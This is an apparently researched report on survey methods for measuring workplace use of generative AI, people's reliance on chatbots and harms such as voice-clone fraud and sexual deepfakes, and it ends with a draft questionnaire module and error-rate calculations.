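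Bick and colleagues report that the RPS sample closely matches government surveys on employment, hours, earnings, length of time in a job and work from home, none of which they used to select people. ChatGPT use in the RPS also resembles the rate in a survey that sampled addresses at random and included people without internet access. These checks are better than those of most online surveys, but they only partly address the worry that people who join survey panels are keener on software than other people. The most overrepresented degree subject in the 2024 RPS was computing, mathematics and statistics, which supports that worry. The pulse survey, which samples households at random, agrees with the RPS but uses a looser definition of AI use. Overall, the evidence suggests that between a quarter and two fifths of US workers were using generative AI in their jobs in late 2025.

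### Workers' answers against firms' answers

Crane, Green and Soto (2025), in *Measuring AI Uptake in the Workplace*, an earlier Federal Reserve comparison, found rates of 20 to 40 percent in surveys of workers and 5 to 40 percent in surveys of firms. Allen updated this for late 2025 with four figures:

- 18 percent of firms used AI, according to the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS).
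- 41 percent of workers used generative AI, according to the RPS.
- 54 percent of workers were at firms that used large language models, according to executives in the Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty.
- 78 percent of workers were at firms that used any AI-related technology, according to the same executives.

Allen thinks the largest part of the variation comes from what each survey counts and samples. Firms with fewer than 50 employees are 95 percent of US firms but employ 27 percent of workers. They make up 90 percent of BTOS responses and 38 percent of responses to the executives' survey.

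Weighting and definitions explain only part of the 60-point gap between the BTOS and the executives' figure. Weighting the BTOS by employment raises its rate from 18 to 32 percent, and counting only large language models lowers the executives' figure from 78 to 54 percent. Allen offers several possible reasons for the remaining 22 points. People who answer the BTOS may think it asks only about substantial use, 10 to 11 percent of them don't know whether their firm uses AI, and executives may want to look modern.

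The 41 and 54 percent are also harder to reconcile than they look. If people used generative AI only at firms that report using it, three quarters of the workers at those firms would have to be users, which is a lot when fewer than half of workers use it in most occupations. Unless the RPS estimate is too high, some people must be using it at firms where executives report no such tools. Allen doubts that such "shadow AI" is still a major reason for the differences.

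Europe allows a more detailed comparison because the same kinds of survey cover many countries. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) uses the 2024 European Working Conditions Survey, in which interviewers visited about 36,600 workers in 35 countries. They asked whether people used, at work, AI "that simplifies complex mental tasks or makes recommendations", with ChatGPT and DALL-E among the examples. Twelve percent said yes. Henseke then limited the sample to EU employees in the kinds of firm that Eurostat's business survey covers, mainly private ones with ten or more employees. Of these employees, 13.8 percent used AI (range 12.4 to 15.2 percent), compared with 13.5 percent of the firms in Eurostat's survey.

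The match between those two numbers is largely a coincidence, since one is a share of people and the other a share of firms. The correlations are better evidence. The correlation between workers' and firms' answers was 0.87 across 31 countries and 0.86 across 303 combinations of country and industry. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two measures rise and fall together perfectly. Workers and IT managers were questioned separately and in different ways, and they largely agreed on where AI use was high.

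However, a correlation can't show whether the estimated share of AI users is right. It would be just as high if every worker survey in Europe missed half of all users. Henseke's result supports comparing industries and countries, but it doesn't prove that 12 percent was right.

Differences between firms' and workers' answers are also informative. In Slovenia, firms reported about as much AI use as in Germany and Austria, but workers reported roughly half as much. Bosnia and Herzegovina, Italy, Portugal and Serbia also had fewer users among workers than firms' answers would predict. Henseke thinks cases like these probably reflect AI that runs in the background, where employees don't see it. Fewer combinations of country and industry showed the opposite, with many workers using AI but few firms reporting it, as one would expect where employees use chatbots on their own initiative.

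### Usage logs and web traffic

Company logs are an imperfect check on survey answers because their users are not a representative sample of the workforce. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) compares US employment with the occupations that Anthropic's published data assign to conversations with its chatbot, Claude. Computer and mathematical jobs account for 3.4 percent of employment, but 32 percent of conversations in the consumer version and 52 percent in the version that businesses connect to their own software. Food preparation jobs account for 8.8 percent of employment and 0.7 percent of conversations.

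The choice of platform can change a study's result. Yin and Ogut built ten versions of a score for each occupation's exposure to AI, changing only which Claude or Microsoft Copilot logs they used. The estimated link between the score and employment after 2022 varied by a factor of 1.9. Switching from Claude's consumer logs to its business logs reversed the sign of the estimate in every release that had both. The logs also change as prices and products change, so a company's data can appear to show a shift in what workers use AI for when only its customers have changed.

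It is also hard to check survey answers against the content of conversations. Bick and colleagues compared the work tasks for which people in the RPS said they used AI with the tasks that researchers had found in logs from Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot. No two of the four sources had a correlation above 0.4, so the logs differed from one another as well as from the survey. The software that sorts chats has the text but usually not the person's job, so a lawyer's work on a contract can be classified as editing. It put more than 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations under "Edit written materials or documents", a task that belongs to the occupations of only 2.4 percent of workers. The ten most common tasks made up 46 to 61 percent of use in the logs and 22 percent in the survey.

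Web traffic is a cruder check. Henseke cites a traffic-based estimate of 500 million unique ChatGPT users worldwide in early 2024, and notes that these figures can't be used to identify who uses AI at work. Someone with a phone and a laptop may be counted twice, and using AI inside a word processor produces no visit to a chatbot's website. Traffic data can still help check the trend in a survey. If the survey shows use rising by ten points in a quarter when visits were flat, the office should first check whether its own procedures changed.

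### Testing a new question

Cognitive interviews show whether people understand a question, but not how often they answer it wrongly. The four tests below can measure that, and are listed roughly from least to most expensive.

**Split samples.** A survey can split its sample to test the effect of question wording, question order (as the RPS did with its awareness question), reference period, mode, or who in the household answers. Two halves of 1,000 people each would be enough to detect an effect as large as the RPS's, but not one of two percentage points. The test can't show which version is closer to the truth. The RPS team reasonably trusted the higher figure because it could explain why the other version missed some users.

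**Re-interviews.** An interviewer asks some of the respondents the same question again after a week or two. The share who change their answer, divided by 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share who say they use AI, gives what the US Census Bureau calls the index of inconsistency. It is near 0 if answers are stable and near 1 if they are close to random. If 10 percent change their answer and *p* is 36 percent, the index is 0.22, which is moderate. Re-interviews detect careless and confused answers but miss people who hide their AI use out of shame, because they will hide it again.

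**Indirect questions.** In a list experiment, half of the sample sees four harmless statements and says only how many are true of them. The other half sees the same four plus "I used an AI tool for my job last month". The average count in the second half minus the average in the first estimates the share who used AI, without asking anyone to admit it directly. *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era* (Nguyen and Goto, 2024) uses this method to study cheating with chatbots among Vietnamese undergraduates.

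List experiments are less precise than direct questions. If each harmless statement is true of about half the people, a list experiment with 2,000 respondents has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, compared with two for a direct question. *The Social Desirability Atlas*, a review of research on this kind of bias, adds that such methods can confuse people or make a question seem more sensitive. An office should use a list experiment only if it suspects that many people are hiding the truth. Asking people about their colleagues is cheaper, but the results mix hiding with bad guesses, as in the Chicago study.

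**Matching to logs, with consent.** This is the only one of the four methods that compares answers with a record of what people did. In the simple version, the statistical office asks survey respondents for permission to check their accounts, but people who hide their use will probably refuse. In a better version, an AI company asks a random sample of its customers to take part in research, and the statistical office sends those who agree its ordinary questionnaire, with AI as one topic among many. Since all of them are known users, the share who say they don't use AI is the denial rate, *a*. This estimate will still be somewhat too low, because the most secretive customers won't agree to take part.

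The office can't estimate *b*, the share of non-users who claim use, from logs, because a person with no activity on one platform may use another. A small *b* has little effect on a question about use, but for rare events even a few false claims can outnumber the true ones. About 550 known users are enough to measure a denial rate of 15 percent to within three points. The office should repeat the match every two or three years and publish the denial rate beside the survey figure, so that readers can judge how much of a rise in reported use might come from people becoming more willing to admit it.

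## Measuring how much people rely on AI

Even an accurate yes-or-no question on AI use becomes less informative as the rate approaches 100 percent. Internet use reached that stage some time ago. DSIT found that 95 percent of UK adults had been online in the last three months and 86 percent went online every day, so the people who say they don't use the internet are now mostly very old. Questions about skill are more useful. In the same survey, 82 percent of adults without a disability could complete most digital tasks without difficulty, compared with 59 percent of disabled adults.

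Some groups are already close to the point where everyone has used AI. For *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 adults from an online panel in December 2025 and found that 92.7 percent had used a chatbot at least once. That figure is probably too high for the whole country, because panel members are unusually comfortable online (89 percent rated their digital skills as good or very good). About 24 percent of the sample used chatbots daily and 7 percent had only tried one once or twice, but both groups count as "yes" when the question is whether someone has ever used one.

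Wrong answers also distort figures on non-users more when almost everyone uses AI. If 950 of 1,000 adults use AI and 5 percent of them deny it, the survey records about 98 non-users, nearly half of whom actually use AI. A table of reasons for not using AI would then draw heavily on answers from people who do use it.

Relying on AI can mean four things. Intensity is the number of days, hours or tasks for which a person uses it. Replaceability describes what would happen if the tools disappeared. People also rely on AI when they act on its answers without checking them, or when they depend on it emotionally. These kinds of reliance don't always go together. For example, a translator who runs every page through AI may still be able to work without it.

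### Days, hours and tasks

The best simple way to measure intensity is to ask people on how many days in the last week they used AI. The Foundation for American Innovation's draft supplement includes this question, with the answers 0, 1, 2–4 and 5 or more, followed by one on the time spent using AI on those days. Most people can remember last week, and a day means the same to everyone. Enock and Margetts instead used a scale from "never" to "very often" for different kinds of use. What people count as "very often" probably depends on how much others use AI, so a person's answer could fall as their colleagues use AI more, even if their own use stays the same.

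Counting the days on which people use AI can overstate reliance, because a day with one quick question counts as much as a full day of working with AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 39.2 percent of employed adults in the Real-Time Population Survey (RPS) had used generative AI for work in the previous week. Workers used it for only 6.3 percent of all work hours, according to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. If users work average hours, they use AI for about 16 percent of their working time, or between six and seven hours in a 40-hour week.

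Hours become harder to report once people use agents. In an experiment by METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, some software developers struggled to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while the agent ran.

Statistics Canada avoids this problem by asking people what share of their tasks they use generative AI for. But workers decide for themselves what a task is, so one may count writing a report as one task and another as three (outline, draft and edit). Bick and colleagues asked about specific tasks. They found that at least a fifth of the workers who perform a task use AI for it in more than 40 percent of job tasks, but at least half do so in fewer than 3 percent. This gives a much clearer picture, but it requires a long list of tasks for every occupation, which a supplement has no room for.

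### Doing without the tool

The most widely used question on replaceability is how many more hours the same work would have taken without AI. The U.S. Census Bureau included this question in its March 2026 pulse survey for people who had used AI at work in the previous week.

| Extra time the work would have taken without AI | Share of last week's users |
|---|---|
| More than four hours | 15% |
| Three to four hours | 15% |
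| One to two hours | 31% |
| Less than one hour | 25% |
| None | 10% |
| AI made the work take longer | 3% |

Calculating an average from these answers requires a guess about the top bracket. If "more than four hours" counts as six hours and each of the other ranges counts as its midpoint, the average is about two hours per user. Spread over all workers, including the 61 percent who had not used AI that week, this is about 2 percent of a 38-hour week. If the top bracket averages ten hours, the share is 2.6 percent.

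The RPS estimate is almost the same. According to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, workers saved 1.4 percent of all work hours in the fourth quarter of 2024 and 2.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the latest figure in the series. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because the two surveys use nearly the same question and so share its faults. Estimates for single industries are also very noisy. For example, the FRED figure for administrative and support services jumped from 1.3 to 3.5 percent in one quarter.

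The answer scale for time saved needs a wider range at both ends. The Foundation for American Innovation's draft starts at "less than 1 hour", so it has no accurate answer for the 13 percent of users in the Census survey who saved nothing or lost time. At the top, ITIF's *Frequent Generative AI Users Report Saving Hours Weekly at Work* (2025), a summary by a US think tank, reports that in November 2024, 33.5 percent of daily users already said they saved four hours or more. Someone who saves five hours is in the same bracket as someone who saves twenty, so the estimate will miss most further gains among heavy users.

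Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, built their estimate from individual tasks. In a Bank of Korea survey in May and June 2025, 5,512 workers picked their main tasks and reported how AI had changed the weekly time each one took. People who had used AI in the last week saved 3.8 percent of their hours, and about half of them reported almost no change. Savings across all workers were 1.4 percent of hours, compared with 1.8 percent in the RPS for the same quarter. Asking about each task probably makes workers less likely to overestimate their total savings, though the two countries differ in other ways and the interview takes longer.

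Hours are also a poor measure for work a person couldn't do without AI, such as writing to a customer in a language they don't speak. Researchers can instead ask what people would give up to keep the tools. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent would give up 29 percent of their salary to keep AI for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because much of the benefit of AI at work goes to the employer and because some people named a price above their estimated salary.

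### Why reported savings may be wrong

To answer the hours question, people have to imagine a week that did not happen, and they can be badly wrong. In early 2025, METR had experienced open-source developers do tasks with or without AI, assigned at random. The developers recorded their screens and logged their time. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a range from 2 to 39 percent. Yet both before and after the experiment, the developers thought AI saved them at least 20 percent of their time, according to the news site The Decoder. Their average error was about 40 percentage points.

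A statistical office can't correct today's answers by subtracting 40 points, because the tools have improved. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers. The ten who had also taken part in the first were 18 percent faster with AI, and the new recruits were 4 percent faster, though the uncertainty range for each estimate included a slowdown. METR thinks the true gains were larger. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and others declined to take part. Lower pay than in the first experiment probably contributed. But one developer compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. That is evidence of reliance that an estimate of hours wouldn't capture.

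The hours question also covers work that people do only because AI makes it quick. For example, a researcher might have AI build an interactive dashboard that the project hardly needs and that would take days by hand. In METR's survey, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording. Someone who works three times as fast with AI would need 80 extra hours to repeat a 40-hour week without it, but in practice they would skip the dashboard. METR's respondents were volunteers, and only about 2 percent of the people it emailed replied, so the results aren't representative of workers in general. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier experiment, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

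Saved time doesn't necessarily lead to more output either. Suh and Oh asked workers to rate their current output, taking their output before they used AI as 100. The correlation between output gains and time saved was 0.008, practically zero. They conclude that workers mostly use the saved time for leisure during working hours. That conclusion is uncertain, because random errors in both answers would also push the correlation towards zero. Either way, a statistical office should publish these figures as time savings reported by workers, not as productivity growth.

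### Trust without checking

Enock and Margetts asked how much people trusted chatbots to give accurate information on six topics. About 67 percent trusted them at least somewhat on health and 69 percent on legal matters, but only 38 percent did on personal relationships. Asking by topic is sensible because a wrong answer about health can do more harm than one about a film.

However, these figures measure an attitude. A person can trust a chatbot somewhat and still check everything, or distrust it and act on its answer anyway because they are in a hurry. DSIT found that 74 percent of adults were concerned that AI might give inaccurate information, so if trust is widespread, many people probably hold both views at once. The panel's figures probably also overstate trust, because the panel included many people who used chatbots at least weekly, and these people had 3 to 4.5 times the odds of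 trusting chatbots.

A question about a specific recent occasion would better capture what people do. But people may still say they checked the chatbot's answer because they feel they should have, and some will count asking it "are you sure?" as a check.

A statistical office could also test people by showing them an AI answer with a mistake in it and asking what they would do next. It would need an interviewer in the room, since online respondents could paste the answer into a chatbot. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, has tested people with a scam email and a fake social media profile, according to its *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026). People aged 25 to 44 were the most likely to misjudge the profile, although they were highly active online.

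### Emotional support and companionship

Three recent UK surveys give very different rates of emotional or social use, partly because the rates have different denominators. The last column converts each result to a share of the whole sample. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* is from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body.

| Survey | Wording | Published rate | Share of all adults surveyed |
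|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Companionship, emotional support or social interaction, last year | 33% of adults | 33% |
| Enock and Margetts | Personal and emotional support, at least occasionally | 31% of weekly chatbot users | 21% |
| Ofcom | "Conversational purposes" | 12% of AI users | 6% |

The AISI figure falls to 8 percent for weekly use and to 4 percent, or about 80 of the 2,028 respondents, for daily use. Carrigan, in *79% of 16-24 year olds in UK use AI tools*, objects that Ofcom equates conversation with companionship. He is right that the two differ, since people also chat with AI about subjects such as football.

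Definitions matter even more for children. The Australian online safety regulator, eSafety, surveyed 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 in early 2026. Its report, *Talking to machines*, found that 78 percent had used an AI assistant and 8 percent an AI companion. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a survey of 1,060 US teenagers, 72 percent of whom had used a companion at least once. The US survey must have counted as companions many tools that eSafety classed as assistants, since age can hardly explain a ninefold difference, even if the US teenagers were older on average.

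Survey questions that name only companion apps would miss much of the use of AI for emotional support. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) argues that this often begins by accident, while people are using a general-purpose chatbot for an ordinary task. It cites a survey in which about 25 percent of US users had turned to AI for emotional support.

People can use AI for comfort without depending on it. AISI found clearer signs of dependence in a Reddit community for users of Character.AI, a companion service. During one outage, people posted over 30 times as many messages an hour as usual, and many of those who posted during outages described anxiety, restlessness or lost sleep. Outages let researchers observe how people react to losing the tool, rather than asking them to imagine it. But upset users are the most likely to post, so researchers can't use the posts to estimate what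 share of users are dependent.

### What is known about dependence scales

Psychologists measure dependence with scales, sets of statements that people rate from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Researchers combine the ratings into a score. One scale, the LLM-D12, has separate parts for instrumental dependence, on AI as a tool, and relational dependence, on AI as a companion. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026) cites three other scales from 2025 alone, so there is no standard scale.

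A scale is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. Consistent answers to its statements are a start, but they could equally come from people who simply like AI. Coşkun Aslan, Uncular and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model*, gave the LLM-D12 to 387 regular users with an average age of 25. Scores had no association with need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys thinking hard. The researchers suggest that dependent users may hand work to AI strategically rather than to avoid thinking. If so, people who use AI efficiently may get high scores, as well as people whose reliance on it is a problem.

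*Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) compares young adults who considered themselves dependent on AI with those who did not. The statement "I rely too much on AI chatbots" separated the two groups about as well as "AI chatbots are exciting", so enthusiasm and dependence are hard to tell apart. Even participants who called themselves dependent typically gave the lowest possible answer to a statement about being emotionally dependent. Few participants used chatbots for companionship.

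*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a study of people with suicidal thoughts and other mental health concerns, uses more concrete statements. They include finding it hard to use AI less when one wants to, and continuing to use it even when it interferes with sleep, work or relationships. Someone can like AI without agreeing with these statements. However, the general population may understand them differently from the vulnerable group in the study.

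Statistical offices should not use any of these scales to publish a percentage of people who are "AI dependent". That would require a threshold score, and there is no recognised diagnosis of AI dependence to base one on. Answers to a single concrete question are easier to interpret.

### A draft module

The six questions below would take about two minutes and are for people who have used AI in the last three months. Only those with a job would answer the questions on tasks and time.

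| Topic | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Days | In the last seven days, on how many days did you use an AI tool such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot? | 0 to 7 |
| Tasks | For what share of your work tasks do you currently use generative AI? | Almost all; most; some; almost none; none |
| Time | Without AI, would the same work last week have taken you more time, less time or the same? If more, how much? | Less than 1 hour; 1–2; 3–4; 5–9; 10 or more; I could not have done some of it |
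| Checking | Think of the last time you got advice from an AI tool on health, money or the law. Did you check it with a person or another source before acting on it? | Yes; no; I did not act on it; I have never asked about these |
| Personal use | In the last three months, how often did you use an AI tool to talk about personal problems or for company? | Daily; weekly; less often; never |
| Cutting down | In the last three months, have you tried to use AI tools less? If so, was it difficult? | Difficult; not difficult; have not tried |

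Once nearly everyone uses AI, the number of days on which people use it replaces the yes-or-no question about use as the main figure. This measure is almost ready, though cognitive interviews should establish how people with agents running in the background count days of use.

**Tasks** follows the Canadian supplement so that countries can compare results, and adds "none" for people who have stopped using AI at work. It needs little further testing.

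The **Time** question lets people say that AI slowed them down or made no difference, and its top two brackets together equal the Census Bureau's "more than four hours". The last answer identifies workers who could not easily replace the tool. An office should compare this version with the Census wording in a split sample. It should also try the question on workers whose tasks researchers have timed with and without AI, because a time diary cannot provide that comparison.

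The question on **checking** covers subjects where a wrong answer can have serious consequences. It asks about a single recent occasion because that is easier to remember than a habit. This question needs the most testing, especially to find out what people mean by "check" and whether they admit to skipping it.

The **personal use** question does not include the word "companion", which would exclude people who confide in an ordinary chatbot. People should answer it on a screen, since some will be embarrassed to tell an interviewer.

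Without a full dependence scale, a short survey can come closest to measuring dependence by asking people whether they have had difficulty cutting down their use of AI. A statistical office should first test the question in cognitive interviews, because people may cut down for reasons unrelated to dependence, such as price. Few people would probably report difficulty, so the office should publish only a national figure. The question would not measure whether dependence has harmed anyone.

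An office with room for only two of the six questions should choose those on days and personal use. Both are about things people did recently, while answers to the time question depend on people's imagination and answers to the checking question depend on their honesty.

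## Measuring harm from AI

Surveys have to ask non-users about harm too, since a retired man who has never used a chatbot can lose his savings to a caller using a clone of his daughter's voice. The questions also can't follow the ITU subgroup's advice to ask only about conscious use, because victims often don't know that AI was involved.

### Harms that people can and cannot report

A household survey can count a harm only if the victim knows that something happened. When the ONS rewrote the questions on sexual offences in its Crime Survey for England and Wales, it left out voyeurism (secretly watching or filming someone in private) because victims are often unaware of it and a witness reports the offender instead.

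The same test can sort the harms that AI may cause.

| Harm | What the victim usually knows | What the victim often can't know |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud with a cloned voice or fake video | That they lost money, and what the caller said | Whether software produced the voice |
| Sexual deepfake (a fake sexual image or video of a real person) | That the picture exists, once somebody sends or mentions it | How many others exist, and who has seen them |
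| Acting on wrong advice | That an AI tool gave the advice | That it was wrong, or whether it caused what followed |
| Close monitoring at work | That a system sets their pace or records what they do | Whether the system uses AI |
| Biased automated decision | That a bank or employer turned them down | Whether software decided, and how it treated other people |
| Distorted information | Usually nothing | That what they read was false or slanted |

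Surveys can partly cover fraud, deepfakes, wrong advice and monitoring because victims notice some of the harm, but some figures will still be too low. A survey of victims will miss a fake picture that circulates only in a group chat the victim doesn't belong to, and someone who feels ill after following a chatbot's advice on a drug may blame the drug.

People often can't tell whether a biased decision harmed them. Suppose a hiring program rejects 20 of every 100 women and 10 of every 100 equally qualified men. About ten of the rejected women would have passed if the program had treated them like the men, but none of the 20 can tell whether she is one of the ten. To detect the bias, an investigator needs the employer's records, or pairs of test applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. People can't report being misled by distorted information either, since they wouldn't believe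 a claim they knew was false. Measuring job loss from AI requires employment records, because laid-off workers seldom know why their employer cut staff.

### How crime surveys count victims

Statisticians have long used victimisation surveys to count people who may never have reported what happened to them to the authorities. These surveys ask a random sample of people about crimes they have experienced. The Crime Survey for England and Wales has run since 1981 and asks people aged 16 and over about the 12 months before the interview. The ONS considers it better than police records for measuring long-term trends, because it isn't affected by changes in what victims report or police record.

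The questions describe events and avoid legal terms. Between July 2024 and April 2025, the ONS tested drafts of its new questions on sexual offences with 53 people, most of them in cognitive interviews. Nobody in the focus groups recognised the name of one offence, "causing sexual activity without consent", and interviewees struggled to recall experiences that fitted it. The ONS dropped the broad question and asked about one specific act instead. People could also take "indecent exposure" to include revealing clothing. "Deepfake" and "voice cloning" would probably confuse people too. It would be safer to ask whether anyone has made or shared a fake picture showing the person naked or doing something sexual.

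Respondents also need a clear recall period. The new questions first ask about anything that has happened since the age of 16, then whether it happened in the last 12 months. This probably lets people report an older experience without moving it into the past year. However, when answering about the longer period, some testers included events from before they were 16.

People who say yes then get follow-up questions, such as whom they told and how they knew the offender. The ONS now repeats the question about whom they told after each type of offence, because testers found it hard to answer accurately for several types at once.

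In the last step, statisticians use the details to assign each incident to an offence, following an order of priority for crime types, so victims don't need to know the law. The ONS is reviewing that order to match the rules the police use, according to its *Improving crime statistics for England and Wales* (2026). This step would be especially useful for AI, because an office that keeps the details of each incident can reclassify it when the definition of an AI harm changes. It couldn't do this if it had only recorded a "yes" to a question about AI crime.

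People answer the questions on sexual offences and domestic abuse privately, on a screen, because they underreport these experiences to interviewers. Questions on sexual deepfakes should go in the same part of the survey.

### What existing surveys have found

The official surveys closest to measuring harm from AI publish little or nothing about AI. In the year to March 2026, 7.8 percent of people in England and Wales were victims of fraud, according to the ONS. Its *Crime in England and Wales* reports 4.5 million incidents in the year to June 2026, 11 percent more than a year earlier. Its fraud categories separate bank account fraud from goods that never arrived, for example, but don't record the tools the criminals used, so the figures don't show how much of the increase came from AI.

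The same survey found that 2.1 percent of people had experienced sexual victimisation in the past year, or 2.8 percent of women and 1.4 percent of men. These figures include people who received unwanted intimate images or had their own shared. Of the 16 users of these statistics who answered an ONS consultation, 14 had asked for more data on online offences, but the ONS left out the creation of deepfakes because no specific law banned it when the research took place. Parliament has since passed such a law, and the ONS says it will consider adding a question. The government has told Parliament that it holds no central figures on non-consensual sexual deepfakes, according to Parallel Parliament's *Intimate Image Abuse*.

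A separate online survey of 6,031 children in England and Wales also has no published figure on deepfakes. ONS (2026) reports that 12 percent of those aged 13 to 15 had received a sexual message in the past year. About 2 percent had sent one, and 11 percent of these said that someone had posted it or shown it to others without their agreement. If half of the sample was aged 13 to 15, the 11 percent is about seven children. It also excludes children who never sent a sexual message but had a classmate turn their ordinary school photo into a nude. The ONS planned to add questions on victimisation and bullying in autumn 2026, and a question on deepfakes would fit among them.

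Mexico's statistical office attaches a module on online harassment to its ICT survey. INEGI's *Módulo sobre Ciberacoso (MOCIBA)* (2026) covers 65,057 homes and lists 12 situations, from offensive messages to impersonation, plus "other". None mentions AI. In 2025, 20.4 percent of internet users aged 12 and over had experienced at least one of these situations in the past 12 months. Among the victims, 3.1 percent of women and 2.6 percent of men said that somebody had published or sold sexual images or videos. That is about 0.7 percent of all women and 0.5 percent of all men who use the internet. The rate for women fell from about 1.0 percent the year before.

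The Mexican question would count fake images together with real ones. One follow-up question ("Was the image real?") would give Mexico an official figure on sexual deepfakes at almost no cost, because only a few hundred people would have to answer it. The module leaves out people who are offline, even though strangers can use their photos too.

The best evidence on deepfakes comes from a study that asked children directly. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, and the polling company Ipsos surveyed households in 11 countries, interviewing one child aged 12 to 17 and one parent or caregiver in each. UNICEF's *Deepfake abuse is abuse* (2026) estimates that at least 1.2 million children had their images turned into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year. In some of the countries, this happened to 1 child in 25.

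Crest Advisory, a crime and justice consultancy, surveyed adults for the police in the UK. Jacob Paul reports for the broadcaster LBC that 7 percent of the 1,700 respondents said somebody had used their identity in a sexual or intimate deepfake. That is more than three times the ONS's annual rate for all sexual victimisation, although the figures may cover different periods.

### When the victim can't tell whether AI was involved

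Attribution, or determining whether AI caused or contributed to a harm, is hardest for fraud. A grandmother who gets a call from someone posing as her grandson may not know whether she heard a person or a cloned voice, because a good clone sounds real. Attribution is easier for sexual deepfakes because the people shown know they never posed for the pictures. They can't tell whether someone used AI or ordinary photo editing, but few policies depend on that difference. People who follow wrong advice from AI know they used it, but not whether its answer caused what happened next.

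The simplest way to handle attribution is for the office to count every fraud and every fake image, whatever the method. This gives a sound trend and covers all the victims, but it doesn't measure the share of cases that involved AI.

Asking victims what they believe also takes little effort, and knife crime offers a precedent. Police in England and Wales count an offence as knife-enabled if the victim or another witness believed there was a knife, even if nobody saw it. London's police publish the cases separately. The ONS reports that in the year to March 2026, the victim saw the knife in 56 percent of offences, was threatened with an unseen knife in 19 percent and was injured in 24 percent.

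Victims' beliefs about whether a fraudster used AI are less reliable than their reports of a robber's knife, because fraudsters don't tell victims what software they use. News coverage also changes these beliefs. Suppose 5 percent of frauds involve a cloned voice and all of those victims suspect it. If 5 percent of the other victims also suspect one, about 10 percent of all fraud victims will report a cloned voice. If news stories then raise suspicion among the other victims to 15 percent, the reported share will rise to about 19 percent, even though the true share is still 5 percent.

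A better option is to ask victims about things they could observe and let statisticians judge whether AI was involved. Surveys could ask fraud victims whether the caller sounded like someone they knew and whether they later found out how the fraud worked. Those who did find out should also be asked who told them, because a bank's investigation is stronger evidence than a guess.

The office can then publish a range. In a sample of 10,000 adults, a fraud rate of 7.8 percent gives 780 victims. If 100 of them heard a voice they recognised, and a bank or the police confirmed that the voice was fake in 20 of those cases, between 0.2 and 1 percent of adults were victims of voice cloning. Only the 780 victims would get the follow-up questions.

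Checking answers against police or bank files, with the victim's permission, would narrow the range a little. But this would work only for people who reported the crime, and investigators often don't know how a fraudster produced a voice either.

### Why rare harms are hard to count

Suppose 1 percent of adults were victims of some AI harm last year. A survey of 10,000 people would include about 100 of them. With a design effect of 1.5, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(1.5 × 0.01 × 0.99/10,000), or about 0.24 percentage points, so the office would report a range of roughly 0.8 to 1.2 percent.

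That is precise enough for a national figure but not for much else. The margin of error on a change between two such surveys is 0.34 percentage points, so the rate could rise by a third in a year without the office detecting it. A group that makes up 7 percent of the sample, such as young women, would contain only about seven victims.

Wrong answers are a bigger problem. Suppose a survey of 10,000 people includes 100 victims. If 80 percent of the victims report harm and 1 percent of everyone else wrongly does too, the survey collects 80 true reports and 99 false ones. The measured rate is 1.8 percent, nearly double the true rate of 1 percent, and 55 percent of the reports are false.

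| True rate | Victims who say yes | Others who say yes | Rate the survey shows | Share of reports that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 | 100 | 1.1% | 93% |
| 1% | 80 | 99 | 1.8% | 55% |
| 5% | 400 | 95 | 5.0% | 19% |
| 10% | 800 | 90 | 8.9% | 10% |

Some people report a harm by mistake because they misread the question, click the wrong box or misdate an older event. A 1 percent error rate hardly matters in a survey of AI use, but it can account for most reported cases of a rare harm. With these error rates, the survey overstates any harm that affects fewer than about 5 percent of people, because false reports outnumber hidden cases until a harm is that common.

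The office could correct the figure with the formula for misclassification if it knew the error rates, but small mistakes in those rates would change the corrected figure a lot. If the measured rate is 1.8 percent and 80 percent of victims say yes, the true rate is about 1.6 percent when 0.5 percent of non-victims say yes, 1 percent when 1 percent do, and 0.4 percent when 1.5 percent do.

Follow-up questions are a better remedy, which is one reason crime surveys use them. Suppose that asking what happened, when, and how the person found out removes nine in ten false reports and one in twenty true ones. That leaves 76 true and 10 false reports, so the survey shows a rate of 0.9 percent, and about one report in nine is false. An office that can't afford follow-up questions should not publish a rate for a rare harm.

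If the children in UNICEF's deepfake study made mistakes at the same rates, the true figure for the worst-affected countries would be about 3.8 percent rather than 4 percent, so that result is fairly safe. The total of 1.2 million is less certain because it includes countries with lower rates, where false reports would make up a larger share of all reports. UNICEF is right to say "at least" 1.2 million only if unreported cases outnumber false reports.

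A 1 percent error rate can't explain the 7 percent in the Crest Advisory survey. However, 51 percent of the people who said they were victims also said they had gone to the police. About 49 million people aged 16 and over live in England and Wales, so 7 percent would be 3.4 million victims and more than 1.7 million reports. Police there recorded 217,567 sexual offences of all kinds in the year to March 2026. Some reports never become recorded offences, and the 7 percent may cover many years, but it is hard to see how deepfake reports alone could equal about eight years of recorded sexual offences. More likely, many respondents answered carelessly or misunderstood the questions, and people who wrongly say yes to one question may do so again on the next.

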